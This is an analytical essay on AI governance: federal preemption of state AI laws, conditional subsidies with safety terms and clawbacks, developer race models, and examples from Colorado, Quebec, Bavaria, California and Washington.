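The US federal government can weaken state AI rules even if no company threatens to leave. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which argues that state laws create 50 different sets of rules and sometimes regulate beyond state borders. The order told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

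The order also directed the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state AI laws and, as far as the law allows, to deny states that have them part of their federal broadband funding. It told other agencies to consider giving grants only to states that don't pass such laws, or that agree not to enforce them while receiving the money.

This threat seems to have had some effect before the government carried it out. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that the threat influenced Virginia lawmakers to hold back on AI legislation, even though the Commerce Department missed its 90-day deadline for naming the onerous laws. When the Texas governor signed his state's AI act in June 2025, he wrote in a statement filed with the Texas Legislature's text that he would tell agencies to protect the state's federal funding if a federal ban on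 state AI rules passed.

Colorado went further and weakened a law it had already passed. Its 2024 AI Act, which dealt with algorithmic discrimination, faced lawsuits from the developer xAI and the US Justice Department. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement based on giving people notice. The privacy group EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements" (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

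Colorado's change to its AI law is the clearest evidence so far of a region relaxing an AI rule under outside pressure. But the known pressure came from lawsuits, not from a rival state's offer. An economist who looked only at the change in the law might mistake it for the result of competition.

The executive order can't cancel state laws by itself, and Congress has so far refused to do so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, according to the think tank Center for American Progress. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) calls the decision a clear rejection. In December a group of technology companies failed to get a similar provision into a defence bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

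### The 2026 preemption bills

Preemption is the power of federal law to override state law. In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would have barred state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* (2026). The legal think tank LawAI opposed the draft as written, but said a version that overrode fewer state laws and gave the federal government somewhat more power would be an excellent first step.

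In July the two introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which uses the same computing threshold as SB 53 but requires more of developers. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office, developers with at least $1 billion in recent AI spending would need an independent audit every year. The very largest developers would also have to hire a federally licensed organization to check continually whether they were keeping catastrophic risk acceptably low. The Commerce Department could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, and $10 million for defying a suspension.

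In return, states could not impose new requirements on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. According to the summary, this clause is aimed at laws like SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. States could still regulate the companies and people who use AI, and protect children. Their attorneys general could choose to receive developers' reports and help enforce the federal law.

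In November, Trahan published a summary that instead calls for "floor preemption", under which a state law would survive if it protected people more than the federal law did. Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill is being rewritten for the House that Democrats will control from January 2027. Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the president could still veto it. At the end of November 2026, no federal law had overridden SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

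### Would one national rule end the race?

The bill's sponsors argue that the most advanced AI systems "are built in one state and used in all 50", quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). A national government considers harm to people in every state, and a developer can't escape its rules by moving from one state to another. The FRONTIER Act would also cover any developer that operates in US interstate or foreign commerce, so an American company couldn't avoid it just by training a model in Abu Dhabi.

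The case for national rules is strongest when state rules apply only to developers located in the state. Suppose a model would cause 60 units of harm with no rule. California's rule would prevent 55 of them, but developers could escape it by moving to Nevada. A national rule that prevents 40 units would then reduce the harm from 60 to 20. It would hardly matter whether the national rule allowed stricter state rules, since developers could escape those by moving.

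If California's rule is market-based and developers follow it everywhere, the harm is already down to 5. A national rule that overrides California's would raise it to 20, while one that only sets a minimum would leave it at 5. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are closer to this market-based case. They still apply to developers that move, so a race between states isn't a strong reason to override them. But the FRONTIER Act's duties are stricter than theirs in most respects, so it might improve safety even if it overrode them. The harm from overriding them would come later, if states wanted to respond to a new danger and Congress did not.

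Relying on California has problems too. People in other states can't vote for the legislators who write its AI laws. A state with no AI industry may also regulate too much, since it would lose few jobs if developers became less profitable. And a developer that has to follow several different laws may spend money on lawyers that it could have spent on testing. SB 53 and the RAISE Act have nearly identical texts, which reduces this last problem for now, but other states could write very different laws.

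A national minimum would leave the strictest state regulators in place and stop other states from setting weaker rules. There would still be some disputes over whether a state law was more protective than the minimum. For example, a law that requires faster incident reports but fewer audits could be stricter or weaker, depending on which a court values more.

None of these proposals would stop states from subsidizing AI companies. The executive order asks for a national framework that does not override state laws on data centre infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms. The FRONTIER Act would restrict states' rules for developers but not their tax breaks. As Revesz argued about pollution rules, states would keep competing in other ways, in this case by offering money or weaker local rules on power, water and land.

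## Can subsidies be made to buy safety?

If regions are going to subsidize AI companies anyway, they could ask for safety work in return. This could raise safety investment, but a region that tries it alone will usually have to pay for the work itself or lose the firm. The arguments are mostly theoretical, and the evidence on whether governments get their money back from firms that break promises comes from factory subsidies. The terms of recent AI subsidies are direct evidence, but in the US they cover power, water and jobs, not how developers test their models.

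### Duties, checks and clawbacks

A conditional subsidy needs a measurable duty, a way to check that the firm meets it, and a clawback, which makes the firm repay the money if it breaks the terms. Haskell County's agreement uses a simple version for jobs, requiring the company to pay the county more if it creates too few.

A safety subsidy might give a developer a tax break on condition that an outside auditor tests each new model for dangerous abilities before release. Officials could easily check whether the audit took place. A developer's promise to spend a tenth of its compute on safety would be much harder to check. Gan notes that outsiders can detect and count compute, and that cloud providers can see whether a customer is training or running a model, but that telling safety research from capability research is harder. Genuine safety research can also make a model more capable.

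*Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026), which is about AI systems in poorer countries, argues that anyone who funds an AI system should require independent evaluation from design through deployment. It also argues that the project's own budget should pay for the evaluation and that the contract should guarantee publication in advance, before there are any findings to suppress. A region could attach both conditions to its subsidies. Guaranteed publication matters more for safety, since a developer that can keep a bad audit secret has less reason to fix the problem.

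The region also has to give the auditor a reason to inspect carefully. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models governments that pay private regulators to inspect AI companies. Suppose a careful inspection costs the regulator 1 and the government pays 3. If the government pays for every inspection, the regulator earns 3 by inspecting carelessly and 2 by inspecting carefully, so it inspects carelessly. If the government pays only when the regulator catches a company misbehaving, the regulator can still lose money by being careful. When careful inspection deters every company from misbehaving, the regulator catches nobody and loses 1.

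Bova and colleagues recommend paying the regulator unless it missed unsafe behaviour it should have found. A careful regulator then earns 2, while a careless one earns nothing once the government discovers what it missed. This resembles a clawback, but it falls on the regulator rather than the developer. It works only if the government can find out what the regulator missed, so the region still needs some expertise of its own.

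The clawback has to be large and likely enough to outweigh what a developer saves by breaking the terms. Suppose a developer receives a grant of 50 on terms that cost it 20 to meet. If the region takes back the whole grant whenever it notices a breach, the developer will comply when the chance of being noticed is above 40%, because 40% of 50 is 20. If the region recovers only half the grant, the chance has to be above 80%.

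Regions can avoid some of this by paying in stages. A city that hands out compute vouchers every month can stop as soon as a developer misses an audit, instead of having to sue for money the developer has already spent.

### Why a rival can win without terms

If region A offers the same grant of 50 with safety terms that cost the developer 20 to meet, the offer is worth only 30 to the developer. A competing region B can then win with a grant of 31 and no terms. B pays 19 less than A offered, and the safety work doesn't get done.

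| Circumstances | Value of A's offer to the developer | Grant that wins for B |
|---|---|---|
| Only A has terms, and the developer likes both regions equally | 30 | 31 |
| Only A has terms, and the developer would earn 40 more in A | 70 | 71 |
| Both regions must impose the terms, and the developer likes both equally | 30 | 51 |

A could keep the terms and still win by offering more. To beat an unconditional grant of 50, it would have to pay just over 70, so A's taxpayers would bear the whole cost of the safety work. They might accept this if most of the harm from an unsafe model fell on them. But in the earlier game the host bore only 5 of the 60 units of harm, and a government that counts only harm to its own residents wouldn't pay 20 to prevent 5.

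The terms can remain in place without such a payment if the developer strongly prefers A. California is the obvious example, because so many AI researchers live there. But a region that developers already prefer has little reason to subsidize them and can regulate them instead. The regions most eager to pay are often those that developers would otherwise ignore, so they have the least bargaining power to demand difficult terms.

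If every bidder must impose the same terms, B can't gain an advantage by leaving them out. Suppose A and B each value the developer at 50 and bid up to that amount. The developer receives 50 with or without the terms, but with them it must spend 20 of that on safety. It therefore pays for the safety work with money the regions would have given it anyway. Slattery found that bidding leaves firms better off and states collectively worse off, so there may be a good deal of money to redirect this way.

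A company can refuse a subsidy, so its conditions can't cost the company more than the subsidy is worth. If a state's tax break saves a developer $10 million a year, the state can't use it to obtain $20 million a year of testing. Only a law that applies whether or not the company takes the money could require that much.

### Rewarding safe developers and punishing unsafe ones

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares rewards and punishments in a model of a race between two developers. In each round, a developer either works safely, which takes extra resources, or skips safety and moves faster. A developer that wins by skipping safety risks a disaster in which it loses all its gains. Developers gradually copy whichever strategy earns more.

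Let s be how many times faster a developer moves when it skips safety, and p the chance that skipping it ends in disaster. If both developers skip safety, they finish s times sooner but keep their gains only with probability 1 − p. Both are better off skipping it if s × (1 − p) is greater than 1. When s is 1.5, this is true if p is below 33%.

At the other extreme, when p is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78% in this example, developers tend to work safely without any encouragement. When p is between 33% and 78%, both developers would do better if both worked safely, but one that skips safety against a careful rival takes the whole prize, so unsafe work spreads.

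In the model, safe developers can punish a careless rival by slowing it down, for instance by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to collaborate. They can also reward a safe rival by helping it speed up, for instance by sharing staff or knowledge. Either choice slows the developer that makes it.

Punishment reduces carelessness in the middle range of risk, even if it slows the punisher as much as the rival. But when the risk is below 33%, effective punishment can hold back developers that should be moving fast, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. Rewards don't have this problem, but they help only if the recipient gains more speed than the giver loses. If the giver loses 1.5 units of speed and the recipient gains 3, developers that reward each other tend to displace careless ones at any risk above 44%, rather than only above 78%.

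Few developers keep giving rewards for long, because a developer that works safely without giving them is faster than one that does. Rewards can still move developers away from carelessness. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice when nobody knows how risky a technology is, and that punishment may be more effective when the risk is clearly high.

Jensen and colleagues describe this work as a study of government taxes and subsidies, but the rewards and punishments come from other developers. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026), a separate study of cooperation, models an outside institution that spends a budget on changing the players' payoffs. Because the institution isn't a player, nobody can outcompete it. A region with a conditional subsidy is also outside the race between developers, but it competes with other regions,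 and B's offer of 31 can beat it.

The reward in Han and colleagues' model is also more speed. A region could come closest to this by offering extra compute to developers that pass an outside test. The extra speed is harmless in their model because a developer that works safely never causes a disaster. It could be dangerous in Jensen and colleagues' model, where even a careful developer's system becomes harder to keep safe as it becomes more capable.

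An experiment suggests that money may have less effect on developers than these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds. Unsafe choices paid more and moved a player 1.5 steps instead of one, but they raised the player's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Unsafe choices were about as common when the maximum was 90% as when it was 60%.

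Fernández Domingos and Han found, in analyses they had not planned in advance, that people were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and when they were falling behind. A clawback raises the expected loss from an unsafe choice, much as a higher risk of a setback did in the experiment. If companies behaved like these 338 participants, a developer that was losing the race might take the unsafe option and risk the clawback. But a company has lawyers and accountants who can work out what a breach would cost, so it may well respond more to the penalty.

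### Paying for the safety work itself

A region could also pay part of the cost of safety training without bargaining. In Tsoy's model of firms that build products on one provider's AI model, firms do more safety training when it becomes cheaper. Suppose doubling the safety data halves the accident rate, and a region pays 30% of the cost. A firm that would have spent $100,000 then does about $120,000 worth of training. The region pays $36,000 of this, and the firm's own spending falls to $84,000. The region therefore spends $36,000 to get about $20,000 of additional training, because most of its money pays for work the firm would have done anyway.

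Tsoy finds that the region should pay the firms if they do some safety training of their own, and pay the provider if they do none. Higher fines for accidents also increase safety training and cost the public nothing, but they reduce profits and may slow the adoption of AI. These results assume perfect enforcement. In practice, a firm might relabel ordinary product work as safety training, just as a developer might relabel its compute.

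Shanghai comes closest to this approach by funding security and testing platforms that other firms can use. Firms do not have to use these platforms to receive the city's much larger subsidies for compute.

### Quebec

Quebec gives AI companies tax credits and separately funds public research. Safety research developed around the public research, while the main tax credits for companies have no model safety conditions.

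To claim the e-business credit described earlier, a company needs at least six eligible employees, must earn most of its income from information technology, and must be certified by the province's investment agency. Academica's *QC introduces budget for 2025-26* reports that the province then added a credit for research, innovation and commercialization. A developer can use a research credit to employ people who study the safety of its models, but it gets the same rate for employing people who make the models more capable. The credits might therefore increase or reduce safety, as cheaper compute might in the race model.

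Most of the public research money has gone to Mila, the Montreal AI institute that Yoshua Bengio founded. Quebec granted it $36 million in February 2026. According to Mila (2026), the grant is meant to attract and train talent, get businesses to adopt AI, and keep Quebec a leader in "ethical and responsible" development. The announcement doesn't set aside any of the money for safety research. A federal grant to Mila has similar goals, including new skills, commercial use of AI, and economic and social benefits (Government of Canada, *Grants and Contributions*).

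It is not clear whether Quebec or the federal government has paid more. Someone who works at Mila said in a statement on openparliament.ca that two thirds of the investment in the institute came from the province and one third from the federal government. But IJF, a Canadian journalism foundation, has published figures that Mila registered in July 2025, in which Quebec's economy ministry provided $7.2 million of $21.2 million, or about a third. Most of the rest came from federal bodies and from CIFAR, the research organization that helps run the federal AI strategy. The two sets of figures may cover different years or kinds of funding.

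*Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Soltys, 2026) reports that LawZero, an organization devoted to safety, later began inside Mila and that many of its researchers have links to the institute. Bengio launched it in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. LawZero is building an AI system that monitors other AI agents and blocks harmful actions. The national governments of Canada and Germany, not Quebec, have since committed "up to" C$300 million (LawZero, 2026).

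Quebec's spending probably helped by keeping a large group of researchers in one city, and some of them then decided to work on safety. The province's grants did not require that work, and another region could spend as much on an institute whose researchers had other interests. LawZero is also using the money to open an office in Berlin, so a safety laboratory can expand to a second host region much as a company can.

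When a region funds public research instead of subsidizing companies, it doesn't have to persuade a developer to accept safety terms, and a rival region can't win the project by dropping them. But publishing a better safety test doesn't make any developer use it. A region also tends to spend too little on such research, since most of the people a better test protects live elsewhere. That may explain why national governments are paying for more of it. In June 2026, Canada's new AI strategy committed over $200 million to Mila, two similar institutes and the Canadian AI Safety Institute, for safety research as well as commercial work, according to BetaKit's *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*.

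### Bavaria and the limits on state aid

Bavaria also separates research funding from company support. The state government launched its Hightech Agenda in 2019 and later expanded it to about €3.5 billion. The program pays for roughly 1,000 new professorships, at least 100 of them in AI. It also paid for specialized AI computing at the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre near Munich, mainly for researchers.

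There seems to be no published figure for the share that goes to safety, but some Bavarian money clearly does. The state's economics ministry has helped build up a Fraunhofer institute in Munich that studies how to make AI dependable in products such as cars. This work is valuable, but it addresses something closer to the problem Uber had in Arizona than to the risk that a general-purpose model helps someone make a weapon. Munich's two big universities also run a graduate school in reliable AI, mostly with federal money.

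The state supports companies through other programmes, including grants for joint projects between firms and research institutes. It has also spent about €1.6 million helping smaller firms comply with the EU's AI Act. This buys some safety because it may help firms understand their duties sooner, but those duties come from EU law, not from the subsidy.

EU law limits how much Bavaria can give a company. A member state or region may not give aid that distorts trade between member states unless an exemption covers it or the European Commission approves it. Under the general exemption for research, governments can normally pay a large company up to 50% of the cost of industrial research and 25% of the cost of developing a product, with higher rates for small firms. These limits mostly don't apply to independent research at a public university.

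For big investment projects, the Commission can also stop a region from paying more than it needs to. Germany planned to give BMW €45 million to produce an electric car in Leipzig, Saxony. In 2014 the Commission allowed only €17 million, because investing in Leipzig would cost BMW that much more than investing in Munich. In terms of Slattery's formula, the rule lets a region make up for the firm's lower profit but not match a rival's bid.

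These limits restrain the bidding but don't protect safety terms. If every region could pay at most 50 in the earlier example, B would still win by offering 31 with no safety terms. A common safety rule would solve that problem, and EU regions have one in the AI Act. Bavaria, for example, can't waive the Act's requirements for developers of powerful general-purpose models.

### California's public computing cluster

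California's SB 53 includes a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to support AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable". The law calls for a consortium of academics, labour representatives, consumer advocates and technical experts to design the cluster, which would preferably be housed within the University of California. By January 1, 2027, the consortium must report on the cluster's estimated cost and propose rules on who may use it.

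This part of the law takes effect only once the legislature funds it. At the end of 2026 CalCompute was still a plan, so it had not yet supported any safety research.

Access to public compute could be a good way to provide conditional support. The operator of a public cluster can reserve time for safety research, ask for results, and cut off a user that breaks the rules, without having to recover any cash. Academic safety researchers would probably benefit most, since they have much less compute than developers do. A leading developer wouldn't change its behaviour to get access, because it already spends billions of dollars on its own compute.

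### The terms on data centre tax breaks

US states attach terms to tax breaks for data centres. Bloomberg Tax's *States Target Data Center Tax Breaks With Rollbacks, Guardrails* (February 2026) counted at least 27 bills in 14 states that would end the incentives or add stricter requirements on energy, water and construction. The table gives examples from 2025 and 2026. Washington's proposal is unusual because it would regulate data centres while ending the tax break.

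| Region | Status | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Tax exemption approved | Use municipal water and clean energy, meet efficiency standards, pay for its own electricity |
| South Dakota, Colorado, New Hampshire | New incentives reported in early 2026 | Restrictions meant to prevent harm to local communities |
| Texas | Tax exemption in force | Invest at least $200 million, typically over five years, and create jobs |
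| Haskell County, Texas | Agreement signed in 2026 | Invest at least $1 billion in the first phase and create 50 jobs |
| Washington | Proposed on November 30, 2026 | Pay for power, meet water standards, help meet clean energy goals, disclose water and energy use |

The terms that Levy, Bloomberg Tax and Robinson describe cover site safety, local costs, jobs and disclosure, but none concerns model safety. Even the disclosure bill that Virginia's governor vetoed in 2025 was about noise and water use.

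This is not surprising, since voters who live near a data centre notice its noise and their own electricity bills. Another, more practical obstacle is that the tax break often goes to a data centre operator rather than a developer. A safety condition on a tax break for Oracle's chips in Abilene wouldn't bind OpenAI unless Oracle wrote it into their contract. A state could require that by giving the tax break only to operators whose largest tenants publish outside audits, but a developer might then rent from an operator in another state.

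A state can impose duties on data centres without offering a subsidy, as Washington's proposal would do. Governor Bob Ferguson wants to end the last tax exemption for new data centres, which his office says would raise more than $25 million a year (*Governor Ferguson announces plan to end data center tax breaks*, 2026). Data centres would have to pay for their power without raising other customers' bills. Robinson reports that the proposal would also bar state and local agencies from signing nondisclosure agreements about data centre projects.

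A company can avoid a condition on a tax break by declining the money, but it would have to build outside Washington to avoid these rules. If the state had attached safety terms to the tax break, it would also have had little leverage, because data centre operators as a group would have refused terms that cost them more than about $25 million a year.

The industry's Data Center Coalition replied with an exit threat, saying that ending the exemption could hurt the state's "ability to compete for investments" (Santos, 2026, *Washington state sets its sights on data centers*). The group had said much the same about an earlier bill to regulate data centres, which stalled in 2026. Ferguson expects the new rules to pass in the session that begins on January 11, 2027, partly because public opinion has turned against data centres. More than 100 organizations want the state to go further and pause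 new construction.

### Do governments take the money back?

Governments have enforced the job requirements attached to subsidies, but often only in part. General Motors promised Ohio it would keep its Lordstown plant open in return for tax credits, but closed it in 2019. The state could have demanded about $60 million. In 2020 it settled for $28 million and GM's promise to invest another $12 million in the area.

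If a region gave a developer a grant of 50 and recovered the same share in cash, it would get back about 23. Complying would cost the developer 20, so the developer would break the terms unless the chance of getting caught was above roughly 86%. A safety test cut short would be much harder for a region to detect than a car plant's closure was for Ohio.

Wisconsin did better by tying payment to results. In 2017 it offered the electronics company Foxconn about $2.85 billion in tax credits for a factory with up to 13,000 jobs, payable only as the company hired and invested. Foxconn missed its early targets and did not get the credits for them. In 2021 the two sides replaced the deal with one worth up to $80 million for 1,454 jobs. But local governments had already spent heavily on land and roads, so they could not withhold that money when Foxconn fell short.

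A host has a reason to be lenient about its terms, because enforcing them risks driving the firm away. A higher level of government has less to lose. In 2016 the European Commission found that Ireland's favourable tax treatment of Apple was illegal aid and ordered Ireland to recover about €13 billion from the company. Ireland and Apple both fought the order, but the EU's highest court upheld it in 2024. The case suggests that safety terms would be more credible if a national agency could enforce them even when the region that paid the subsidy didn't want to.

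### Truces between regions

Regions could also agree to stop bidding. In 2019 Kansas and Missouri agreed not to pay companies to move from one side of Kansas City to the other, after years of giving firms tax breaks for moving a few miles. This was an unusually simple case, with two states, one metropolitan area, and moves that created hardly any new jobs. Even so, Kansas passed a law in 2024 to help pay for new stadiums, and in December 2025 the Kansas City Chiefs football team announced it would leave Missouri for Kansas.

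Wider agreements have had less success. Legislators in more than a dozen US states have introduced bills for a compact that would end subsidies aimed at individual companies, but no such compact seems to have taken effect. Since 1995, Canada's provinces have had a common code against paying companies to move from one province to another. The code still allows Quebec to offer a wage credit to every firm that qualifies and to compete for a company's next office.

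A truce among a few states would be especially fragile for data centres. If Ohio, Pennsylvania and Michigan agreed to stop their tax breaks, a company could take its next project to Indiana. Each member would lose projects to states outside the agreement and would be tempted to leave it.

A truce that covers only money might also make safety worse. Lax regions that can't offer cash may stay lax, as in the earlier game where the host bore all the harm. States that agreed to stop offering tax breaks would still want data centres, and might offer faster permits and fewer inspections instead.

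States would improve safety more by agreeing on the conditions attached to subsidies than by agreeing on their size. They could keep bidding against each other, as long as each required the same outside audit of any developer it subsidized. But each state would still gain by dropping the audit, so a national government would probably have to require it.

The US government could attach safety conditions to a subsidy it already offers. Robinson notes that a 2025 federal law lets companies deduct the full cost of servers in the first year, wherever in the country they install them. If Congress made that deduction depend on a safety audit, no state could attract a developer by waiving the audit. The condition would also have to cover developers that rent their servers.
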